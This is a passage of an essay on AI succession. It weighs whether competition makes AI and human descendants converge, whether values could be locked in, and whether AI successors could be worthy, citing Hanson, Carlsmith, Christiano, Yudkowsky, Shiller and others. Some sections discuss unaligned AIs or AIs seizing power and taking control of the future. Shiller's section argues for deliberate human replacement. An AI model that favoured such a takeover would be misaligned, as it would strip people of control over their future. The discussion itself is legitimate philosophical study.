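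Whether those values could compete depends on what Carlsmith, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, can copy everything a competing paperclip maximizer does to gain resources, then use them to create happiness instead of paperclips. If good agents can always do this, their values don't put them at a disadvantage during the competition.

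Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", a being that only wants to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian can't copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for, and even the paperclip maximizer would find it wasteful. An ordinary arms race harms every side, so they all have a reason to make a deal, but the locust has no such reason because it wants to burn the galaxy.

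Carlsmith presents it as an open empirical question whether burning galaxies would give anyone an advantage. One reader of the talk puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. By that estimate, leaving the locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

Millidge's conditions fail for Carlsmith's locusts, which move on before anyone can punish them and never deal with their victims again. Millidge could answer with frequency-dependent selection, since being good at stopping locusts becomes a greater advantage as locusts become more common. But burned galaxies, unlike plankton, don't grow back, so the defence might come too late. Millidge's argument seems stronger for crowded places where agents meet repeatedly, and Carlsmith's for an open frontier. A civilisation spreading through space would contain both environments, and the agents at the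 frontier would reach unclaimed resources first.

### The price of convergence

Applied to Hanson's argument, the earlier example of two lineages with the same optimum implies that only a sixteenth of the gap between biological and artificial descendants would remain after 20 generations. But each lineage's expected distance from the optimum shrinks by the same factor, so only a sixteenth of whatever set our own values apart from the optimum would remain too.

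The more strongly selection makes biological and AI descendants converge, the less it matters which of them succeeds us, but the less secure our present values are in either lineage. If convergence is weak, our values have a better chance of lasting, but it matters a great deal who inherits them. Hanson's case for not minding which kind of descendant takes over is therefore strongest in the futures that preserve the least of what we now value.

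The dilemma applies to values that use resources without bringing a competitive advantage, such as caring for people who will never be able to reciprocate. If Millidge is right that competition rewards honesty and affection, the dilemma doesn't apply to them, because strong selection could preserve them in both lineages. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to stop locusts, despite the dangers of giving anyone the power to impose those limits. Hanson fears that power more than he fears competition.

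In scenario 3, AIs run the economy and humans live on as a secure minority. AIs that spend resources on keeping humans secure will grow a little more slowly than AIs that don't, like the minds that spent a tenth of their growth on play. Selection strong enough to make biological and artificial descendants interchangeable is probably strong enough to end this arrangement. It would equally disfavour biological descendants who spent resources looking after people who could no longer work.

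## When selection leaves values open

Strong competition doesn't always lead two lineages to the same values. The behaviour that succeeds may differ between them, or depend on where each one started. Their values may also have no effect on how well they compete, or the competition may end before their values have changed much.

### What copying does to love and fear

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe the minds of biological creatures as a small corner of the space of possible minds. They warn that many of our moral intuitions and practices assume things about human nature that may not be true of digital minds. A digital mind could copy itself, merge with another, run faster or edit its own tastes. It might have no childhood, no relatives in the ordinary sense and no old age. Several of people's strongest concerns probably evolved because humans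 can't do what such a mind could.

Human babies are helpless for years, and parents can raise only a few. Parents who didn't care whether their babies lived left fewer descendants, so parental love spread. A digital mind that copies itself produces a finished adult at once. The copy needs hardware and electricity but not years of care, and if it fails, its owner can delete it and start another. Selection might still favour minds that choose their successors carefully, but this would be more like quality control in a factory than love for a child.

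Fear of death depends on similar facts. An animal that dies can have no more young, but a mind with a backup from an hour ago loses only an hour of memories if its computer is destroyed. Selection would favour minds that guarded their last copy but didn't waste effort panicking at every shutdown. Similarly, a badly damaged skin cell often destroys itself, because other cells carry the same genes and the body does better without it.

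Copying also changes kinship, because two exact copies of one mind, in a population of many different minds, have a relatedness close to one. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would then favor almost any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Copies might therefore make sacrifices for each other that few human siblings would make, without becoming any kinder to outsiders.

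Friends help each other through illness and bad luck, and they are hard to replace because it takes years to know someone well. An AI that needs help can copy itself, and it can restore itself after an accident. People also rely on love and friendship partly because nobody can switch them off at will. If an AI could edit its affections overnight, its friends would have less reason to rely on them. Friendship with humans might be especially hard for fast minds, because at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute wait for an answer would feel like almost a week.

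In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that digital minds might lose some traits, much as whales lost their feet. In the equation for the pull of selection, such differences give biological and artificial lineages different optima, so a gap between them would remain no matter how long they competed. The size of the gap would vary by trait. For example, both kinds of being need energy, so both might come to use it sparingly, even if only one continued to love its young.

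Hanson could reply that technology causes the gap, whatever a being's ancestry. An emulation in scenario 2 starts with a person's love for her children and fear of death, but it can copy itself, so selection would begin to weaken these feelings. Biological people who learned to stop ageing and edit their brains would change in the same direction. This seems right, but it doesn't show that values would converge, because emulations might become more like other AIs while both became less like people who still have babies.

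### The stag hunt

Even identical creatures in identical surroundings can end up behaving differently, because the best behavior often depends on what others do. Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

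Pairs form at random, and a share p of the population hunts stag. A stag hunter then gets 4p on average and a hare hunter gets 3, so hunting stag pays better only if p is above 75%. If hunters leave offspring in proportion to what they get, and the offspring hunt as their parents did, the share of stag hunters in the next generation is:

p′ = 4p² / (4p² + 3(1 − p))

| Generation | Stag hunters, starting at 80% | Stag hunters, starting at 70% |
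|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 99.5% | Almost 0% |

The two populations face the same payoffs and start only ten percentage points apart, but they end in opposite states. Members of the second population each get 3 when they could have had 4. No single hunter can fix this, because the first one to hunt stag gets nothing.

AIs that deal mostly with other AIs would probably face many situations like this. For example, showing a partner its real plans may help an AI if most partners do the same and hurt it if most of them take advantage. A slight difference in how secretive the first AIs were could therefore determine whether AIs remain open with one another or become secretive and stay that way. Later competition would then preserve the effects of early designers' choices.

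How long these effects last depends partly on the size of the population. In a group of 20 stag hunters, if five switch to hare in the same generation, hare becomes the better choice and the rest start to follow. If each hunter switches by mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others, five or more will switch together about once in 390 generations. To get back, 16 hunters would have to switch to stag at once, which would practically never happen. So small groups eventually end up hunting hare, wherever they started. In a population of a million, independent mistakes would almost never make a quarter of the hunters switch at once, so either state can last indefinitely. But AIs' mistakes may not be independent. If one software update changes millions of copies on the same day, even a huge population could jump from one state to the other.

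Selection may determine how people get their food and still leave their religion open. The researcher bgarfinkel notes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. A reader adds that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in southern China, though the climate and crops are fairly similar. But bgarfinkel thinks technology matters more over long periods, and roughly guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

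### Patient minds

Values can also survive competition if they make no difference to how a lineage competes, because selection can't favour one of two minds that compete equally well. A mind that looks far enough ahead can work as hard as any rival, whatever it finally wants. In the earlier example, the minds that spent a tenth of their potential growth on play had only about 1% of the wealth after 500 years. If they had reinvested everything, as their rivals did, and put off playing until then, they would still have had half.

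Selection can also leave feelings open. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to have more fear of doing it badly. Either feeling would make a mind work harder, so an employer who saw only the results might not know which one it had, though the difference would matter a great deal to the mind.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a more exact version of the idea Carlsmith took from him. It assumes that for any plan an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, humans with similar resources have a matching plan that would gain them about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, like money, so that its owners can decide later how to use it.

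The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move can never hurt you. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method to be sure of winning too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such method.

Christiano presents the idea as an assumption to use in other arguments, and it can fail. One reason is that many people care more about the next few decades than about the next million years, so they might spend wealth that an AI would invest. Christiano thinks this may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but that people who care about the distant future could still match them from then on. The computer engineer Wei Dai replies that if people would, on reflection, want to give the distant future more weight, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what they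 might have had.

People might also fail to copy a plan because they can't understand it. They could leave the copying to an AI of their own, but Wei Dai worries that an AI built to respect its users' present wishes would also respect their mistakes. Christiano answers that he has in mind an AI that respects what its users would want on reflection. They could ask it to make money and keep them in control of the company, and it would pick the business and work out the rest. Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

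Successors pose a more general problem. A mind that loves music has to check that each new version of itself will love music too, while a mind that wants powerful successors of any kind can skip the check. Suppose each new design makes a lineage 20% more capable. The careless lineage produces a design every 12 months, and the careful lineage needs 15 months to produce and check one. After 60 years, the careless lineage has gone through 60 designs and the careful one 48, which makes the careless lineage almost nine times as capable.

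But a lineage that passes on nothing from one version to the next has no values to spread, so selection would probably favour some middle degree of faithfulness. That degree may be lower where there is new territory to claim, because speed is most useful there. Britain lost its American colonies, for example, but they later did much to spread its language and legal traditions.

Values also affect competition if others can see them. A mind that openly plans to turn everything into paperclips once it can do so safely will have trouble finding partners, even if it behaves well until then. Values can also rule out strategies. Carlsmith's locusts burn galaxies to travel faster, and a competitor that wants the galaxies can't do the same.

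If far-sighted minds can overcome these problems, Hanson can't dismiss the paperclip maximizer by asking what environment would favour it, because a patient one could do as well as any other mind. Human values could survive in the same way. If far-sighted minds can't overcome them, minds with fixed aims will lose ground, including any AI that people build to compete for them for ever while keeping exactly their present values.

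Patience also works only if the competition eventually eases. If rivals can always attack, a mind that stops competing to dance will fall behind, even if it has waited a million years.

### How competition could end

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over it. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

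A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that give whoever adopts them an advantage. One country might be able to impose such a government if its economy took off before the others'. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to 95% today. (If its economy grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world as Britain's did, its share would reach about 76%.) Even that much economic dominance might not be enough to impose a government on countries with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

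Rivals might also restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, devised a way to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside power to enforce the rules.

Countries find such agreements harder to keep. Two countries might agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed land accordingly. But the stronger country's share makes it even stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more. Advanced AIs might avoid this problem if they could show each other their code and prove that they would keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because an AI like today's might understand its own code no better than we understand our brains.

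Inspections can also fail. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that appeared to check nuclear warheads correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders could go on hunting and gathering, whatever happened on the mainland, until farmers had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Patient minds that survived until then could do what they had been waiting to do.

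Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these. If it couldn't, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If you think each safeguard has a 30% chance when the earlier ones fail, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To get it below 1%, you would have to give each safeguard a chance of about 79%, or be almost certain of one of them. The true figure could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and still allow competition. It could also be lower, because the formula leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or AIs seize power first.

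The same numbers pose a problem for Hanson's convergence argument, which depends on lasting competition. They imply a 66% chance that at least one safeguard exists, and selection would stop in some of those futures.

### Values that copy exactly

Lock-in is a state in which some set of values is so securely dominant that competition no longer changes it. Many emperors would have wanted this, and Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, asks why they couldn't achieve it. They died, and their heirs had different aims. New generations replaced old ones, no government could watch everybody, and bad weather or shortages disrupted their plans. Digital minds, however, need not age, and whoever controlled the computers they ran on could watch everything they did and restore an earlier version if anything important changed.

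Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI with human-level abilities would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. Institutions built from such AIs could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Digital copying makes this possible because computers can correct errors. Suppose an AI stores its goals in three places, and any given binary digit has a 1% chance of flipping in each copy between checks. The AI compares the copies and goes with the majority, so it gets a digit wrong only if that digit flips in at least two copies, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. With 11 copies, the chance of an error falls to about one in two billion. If every AI in a population corrects its goals in this way, selection has no variation in goals to act on.

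This works only if the copies fail independently. A design flaw or an attacker could corrupt all 11 at once. A stored goal may also come to mean something different to an AI that keeps learning, and today's neural networks have no separate file of goals that engineers could protect. One solution would be to store a whole mind and run an unchanged copy of it whenever a new question came up.

Karnofsky points out that a society open to change keeps getting new chances to choose lock-in, whereas a few years of lock-in could become permanent. If an open society has a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each century, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years.

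Outside attack could still upset a locked society, and Karnofsky thinks this source of change is the most likely to last. The threat would end if the first country with advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, or if the great powers divided up the galaxy and kept to their agreement. He is far from confident in this reasoning.

Lock-in could protect the arrangement in scenario 3, since AIs that used resources to keep humans secure would no longer lose ground to less generous rivals. But it can preserve only the values that exist when it begins. If competition has already eliminated anything like parental love among the AIs that take power, lock-in will not restore it.

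Hanson doubts that digital minds make lock-in much more likely. He also sees no reason for people worried about value drift to focus on AI, since genetic engineering will allow more changes to humans too.

Assadi's paper partly supports Hanson on lock-in. Leaders who never aged could stay in power indefinitely without AI, and reliable lie detectors might help them keep agreements with one another. But a human leader's mind would change over the centuries, and nobody could restore it to an earlier state. AI therefore probably raises the risk of lock-in, though people might achieve a weaker form without AI.

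A more basic objection is that AI can't take away control that humanity never had. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming, states and slavery should spread. As long as competition or random drift stays strong, bgarfinkel argues, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". bgarfinkel suggests clearer worries, such as that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle some things for good. Either could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed much more because of politics than because of the technology's design.

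One reader replies that humanity might have the potential to control its future even if it has never done so, and that misaligned AI could destroy this potential. Lock-in matters more on this view than in bgarfinkel's history. If AIs are going to fix the world's values either way, the people who build them may have a choice that no earlier or later generation has.

The table shows which step of the convergence argument each condition defeats, and what evidence would show that the condition holds.

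| Condition | Step it defeats | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and artificial minds have different constraints | Both kinds of descendant face much the same environment | Under competition, emulations lose their love of family or fear of death, while biological people in the same economy keep theirs |
| One environment allows several stable outcomes | The environment fixes which behaviour succeeds | Groups of the same AIs, given the same tasks but different starting habits, settle into different customs and keep them after small disturbances |
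| Values don't affect competitive conduct | If both kinds of descendant behave alike, it matters less which we leave the future to | AIs with different final aims gain resources equally fast over many redesigns, then use them differently once they are safe |
| Selection stops | Competition continues | A government, treaty or strong defence protects costly practices for many generations, or AIs keep the same goals through repeated copying, learning and attempts to corrupt them |

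## What is lost if the successors' values differ from ours

Selection may produce successors that care about nothing we care about. Whether that would be bad depends on what makes a future worth having. Torres sorts views on extinction through AI into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if it happens in a bad way, for instance because AIs kill people. On further-loss views, the world also loses something once humans are gone. On pro-extinctionist views, the world would be better without us. We can look for a further loss by supposing that the handover is peaceful, as in scenario 4, and considering only what comes afterwards.

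### Better lives than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias and ageing.
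3. So artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans do, and use fewer resources.
4. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice changes who will exist.
5. So we should let the human race end and spend its land, energy and materials on artificial creatures.

Shiller supports the fourth premise with the example of climate change. It would be wrong to keep heating the climate for our own profit. Yet doing so would make no particular person worse off, because the policy would also change which people meet and have children, and its victims would not otherwise have existed. If we still have a duty not to lower future wellbeing in this way, Shiller finds it hard to see why we would have no similar duty to raise it.

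Shiller proposes carrying out scenario 4 deliberately, without force or suicide and without barring anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

One objection is that we could improve ourselves instead. Shiller replies that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that even perfect humans would need farmland and living space. Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans with lives worth 5 units each, or 20 billion artificial creatures with lives worth 9. The totals are 50 billion and 180 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

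Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This concession weakens the case for extinction. If AIs can leave the Earth, they have a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars to use, and leaving one to humans would barely reduce their resources. Scenario 3 would then be nearly as good as scenario 4 by Shiller's own standard.

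Shiller grants that some readers will treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The second assumption looks weakest, because developers can't yet choose an AI's character trait by trait, as shown by the model that went wrong after training on bad investment advice. Shiller's creatures are "deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise, good-humored" because their makers wanted them to be. The argument therefore supports replacing humans with beings that have the best human virtues, but not with whatever AIs competition happens to produce.

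### Whether we should want what they want

Faggella, the organiser of the "Worthy Successor" symposium, wants a successor to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, and the title of his interview with Faggella gives his condition for making way: *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

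A successor with almost any values could meet these criteria. One of Carlsmith's locusts might do so by being conscious and continually inventing faster ways to burn galaxies. Faggella could say that burning galaxies creates no new value, but he would then need a view about what is valuable, which is the matter in dispute.

Christiano separates the question of whether an AI's experiences matter morally, so that we could wrong it, from the question of whether it would be good if the AI got what it wants. Compassionate people may treat a yes to the first as a yes to the second. We shouldn't torture a conscious AI, but that doesn't mean we should give it control of the universe, just as a duty not to torture a dictator doesn't mean we should let him rule a country.

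Christiano thinks the second question matters far more in the long run. A conscious paperclip maximizer would add one mind to the universe and fill the rest with paperclips, whereas an AI that felt nothing but wanted people to flourish could fill it with happy lives. Under Rees's condition, the paperclip maximizer could take over but the AI that felt nothing could not.

Christiano says it would be just as accurate to think of AI descendants as corporations as to think of them as children. The comparison to children often leads people to expect AI descendants to have interesting aims. But an automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy maximising profit, or a distorted version of it, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

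Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor has to be worth at least 90. He believes some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. In his example, which he admits is implausible, we simulate a planet where intelligent life evolves. Once its civilisation is nearly as mature as ours, we show its members the real world and give them control of it.

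Such people would not be trying to do what we want, but Christiano doubts that their moral worth depends on small details of their origin, such as whether their planets are 10% smaller than real ones. He also appeals to the golden rule, arguing that if civilisations everywhere faced the same gamble, they would do better to hand over to one another than to risk extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit this by accepting a new world and giving nothing up. He would therefore test the simulated people first and release them only if they would do the same for others.

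Nobody is going to build an AI this way, so the example shows only that alignment isn't strictly necessary for a good future. Christiano roughly guesses that the chance of getting a good successor, by luck or design, recovers 25% of the expected value we lose by building an unaligned AI. He adds that with more thought he might change this figure to zero or to more than 90%.

He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. If strange artificial minds turned out to be the best thing to fill the universe with, people could decide to create them later. Someone impatient for succession might reply that humans will never decide to do so, however good the reasons. That is possible, but a worthy successor shouldn't lose much by waiting, since stars burn for billions of years.

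### A world without boredom

Yudkowsky thinks very few successors would be worth having. In 2009 he wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are the standards we use to revise our morals. He calls value fragile because losing one part can ruin the rest.

His main example is a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would work out which experience is best, then replay it everywhere it could reach until the end of time. Another mind might have all our pleasures without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel as if it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either.

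Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and whose life stories we could never understand. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if somebody wants it and has the power to create it. Human boredom, for example, is a particular result of how our brains evolved, so most possible minds would lack it and would have no reason to add it.

A simple formula shows how one missing part could do so much damage. Suppose happiness and variety share 100 units of resources, and the value of the result is the square root of the two shares multiplied together:

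V = √(h × v), where h + v = 100

| Happiness | Variety | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If value works like this, successors could rank our values differently from us and still produce a good world, provided they left none out. But even successors who shared all our values could neglect one entirely, depending on how they combined them. A mind that simply adds happiness and variety together, and counts a unit of happiness as worth slightly more, will put all 100 units into happiness and none into variety.

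If value is instead the sum of its parts, losing one of ten equal parts removes only a tenth of the value. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on examples like boredom, and not everyone reacts to them as he does. Someone who thinks only happiness matters has no reason to object to a universe that replays one perfect experience. This raises an awkward question about what wellbeing includes for arguments like Shiller's.

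Another objection is that competition should produce minds that get bored and explore, because a creature that never tries anything new will miss better ways to live. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient mind explores only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and then exploits the best thing it has found. In an arms race between inventive rivals, searching might stay worthwhile for a very long time. Convergence would then keep the world varied, but mostly in areas where variety helps rivals win, which might include engine design but not humor.

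One comment in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post gives rough guesses of how likely other minds are to share three parts of human value. An evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have our kind of boredom, and would probably have no sense of humour. An AI that began as a paperclip maximizer would be less likely than the aliens to have pleasure and pain or boredom, and equally unlikely to have a sense of humour.

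Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had then been very lucky to produce values like ours. Yudkowsky replied that we call it luck because we judge by those same values. Hanson could also object that if nearly every change in values is ruinous, scenario 1 would be ruinous too. Carlsmith agrees that the theoretical arguments for fragility could apply to differences between individual humans' values.

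The answer has to be that human values differ mostly in emphasis. A monk and a comedian both get bored, laugh and want their friends to be real. By the formula, a world that either designed might fall well short of the other's ideal without being worthless. This is plausible for people who have brains like ours and share power, but much less plausible for a single person with unlimited power or for people who have edited their brains for a thousand generations.

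### Loyalty to humanity

Bernard Williams distinguishes between mattering to the cosmos and mattering to us, a distinction Finneron-Burns borrowed from him. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that there is no cosmic point of view. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are. We can do this without believing that the universe prefers us to insects, which Williams considers "truly wonderful".

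Williams's main opponent is the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks that a creature's actual characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality, should decide how we treat it. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains Williams's answer. If those characteristics count because we value them, then being human can count for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, Singer has to rely on the cosmic point of view after all. The same reply applies to Shiller, who lists wit, loyalty and wisdom among the traits of the perfect artificial creature because humans admire them.

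Williams imagines that aliens wiser than us arrive and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He suspects that people who reject the human prejudice might have to collaborate with them. He would resist out of loyalty to his species, which he compares to a people defending its culture against others who want to absorb it. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes his warning that hopes for self-improvement "can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

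The obvious worry is that racists could also appeal to loyalty to their own group. Williams points out that racists have usually had to invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since racists could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that Williams admitted the difference didn't prove that favoring humans is innocent.

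Savulescu is right that the difference in structure matters little. A better defence is to limit what loyalty permits. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not starve the neighbours' children to do it. Grau accepts such a limit, since he holds that being human is one moral consideration among others and that a non-human could have equal or higher status. On this moderate version, people may decline to build their own replacements, but they may not mistreat AIs that already exist.

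This view offers an answer to Hanson's comparison with scenario 1. Parents still love a daughter who changes her religion, and don't love a stranger just because he shares theirs. Someone who thinks of humanity as a family can likewise accept enormous changes in the values of human descendants and still regret scenario 4, however human the AIs' values are. But families also adopt, so if people lived with AIs for generations and came to regard them as relatives, the same loyalty would cover the AIs, and Hanson's description of them as mind children would be true for those people.

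Samuel Scheffler gives another reason to care about who comes after us. He imagines that you will live out your normal life, but that the Earth will be destroyed soon after you die. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that knowing this would make it far harder to go on valuing things than knowing that you yourself will die. He concludes that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

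In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial beings could provide this "collective afterlife", because human-like lives would go on after ours. Whether they could depends on a person's projects. A mathematician's work would keep most of its value if her theorem interested AIs for centuries, but a cancer researcher's would lose nearly all of its value, since AIs don't get cancer. A woman writing down her grandmother's recipes would lose almost as much. The same person may have projects of both kinds, so Scheffler's argument allows our successors' values to differ greatly from ours in some respects and hardly at all in others.

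Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Frick likens humanity to great works of art and the wonders of nature. A museum that owned a Vermeer wouldn't destroy it to make room for a slightly better painting, because we value that particular painting and not just how much beauty the museum contains. If humanity is like that, better successors don't make up for its loss.

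Andreas Mogensen explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* why population numbers alone may not capture what matters about human extinction. Even if humanity never goes extinct, billions of people will die, many of them horribly, but others will survive them.

It is harder to say how much of humanity has to survive to preserve its value. Finneron-Burns notes that people often speak of humanity as something like a corporation, which is separate from its members and can replace all of them. If humanity can do the same, it might survive with only AIs as its members. If it can't, a small human population might be enough, and Frick could accept the token human communities that Shiller proposes for the sake of diversity.

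The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects these to conflict eventually with impartial reasons, which will shift over time to favor ending the species sooner. Our descendants could then face a tragic choice, because neither kind of reason would cancel the other.

### Successors that feel nothing

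AIs might tell jokes, write elegies and comfort their friends without having any experiences. If only welfare matters, a galaxy full of such AIs is worth no more than an empty one. If achievements matter in themselves, the AIs' theorems might still have value. Yudkowsky thinks that a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist, although he admits he doesn't know whether unconscious minds could do all these things. Someone loyal to human culture might be glad that people's songs were still playing. Hanson doesn't mention consciousness in his definition of a descendant, so by that definition these AIs would be as much our descendants as any others.

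The question is urgent for the first two views because competition might favour such minds, as Bostrom feared. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the loss of consciousness perhaps "a total loss". He hopes that any sufficiently capable information processing brings consciousness, but notes that in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

Shiller briefly argues the other side, that an artificial system could feel as we do. Artificial parts increasingly reproduce what neurons do, and neurons seem to control everything we do. If engineers joined enough artificial neurons in the right structure, the result should behave as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to conclude that it also felt as we do. We reason about other animals in a similar way. Shiller doesn't claim to have proved this, and calls it very reasonable to doubt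 that we could ever know whether such a system has feelings.

The comparison with animals is weaker for AIs that learn from human writing. Unlike a dog that yelps when you step on its paw, a language model was trained on millions of descriptions of pain and could produce another whether or not it felt any. Christiano adds that companies will be able to make AIs that are especially good at winning sympathy. An automated PepsiCo might then seem more human than people do, and anyone who doubted it would seem monstrous.

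Hanson replies that the same uncertainty would apply to any heavily altered human. If our biological descendants replaced most of their brain tissue with faster parts and redesigned the rest, they would say they were still conscious. But if the new parts did the same work as the old, they would say so whether or not it was true. Their testimony would be no better evidence than an AI's, and scenario 1 leaves thousands of years for such alterations.

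Hanson is right that ancestry can't settle whether a successor is conscious. A descendant with a silicon brain poses the same puzzle as an AI, even if she has human ancestors. But people can keep most of their neurons, and as long as they do, we have about as much reason to think them conscious as we have for one another. The doubt would also grow with each alteration, which would give people a chance to stop, whereas with AI systems it is there from the start. Hanson's reply works best against people who would welcome any future descended biologically from ours, even one in which hardly any biology is left.

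*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the view that AIs are more likely to be conscious if they are aligned. It suggests that people hold this view because they picture an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer, and cites a Twitter poll as evidence. The poll is weak evidence for that explanation, but the main point seems sound, since an AI's aims don't obviously show whether it has experiences.

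An impartial view can favour replacing humanity even when its successors are probably not conscious. In the earlier example, the artificial creatures' total welfare was 180 billion and the humans' was 50 billion. If there is a probability p that the creatures are conscious, their expected total is 180p billion, which exceeds the human total once p is above about 28%. Someone who simply maximised expected welfare would replace humanity at a 30% chance, and accept a 70% chance of a universe without any feeling in it. Most people would want to find out first whether the creatures are conscious. Unless the answer could never be found, that seems right even by impartial standards, because extinction is permanent, whereas humanity could still be replaced later.

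### What would reconcile Scott Alexander to succession

Alexander partly accepts each of these views. He could be content with AI successors if they met several conditions, the first being consciousness. He would also want them to be many distinct individuals. There are already millions of running copies of GPT, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind.

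He would also want the successors to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal would lead an AI to do some kind of science. But if art began partly as display, as Bostrom suggested, AIs may not make it, because they may relate to individuality differently than humans do. He suspects that music is a by-product of other features of the human brain. Training an AI ruthlessly for a particular goal could remove all of these.

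Alexander doesn't expect merging with AI to preserve what humans value. People have never merged with their tools, even though a surgeon could, for example, implant a sword in someone's arm. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but the humans now add nothing. He thinks a similar period for human-AI hybrids would end before anyone knew how to build them.

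His last condition is that the AIs don't take over by force. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He also argues that beings that would kill us for our planet are not as superior as they think.

None of this seems impossible to Alexander, but he doesn't expect it by default. Producing successors we could be proud of would take deliberate work, and he thinks we would need to do the same work before we could trust them to decide humanity's fate. He therefore doesn't rule out succession, but he opposes simply letting it happen.

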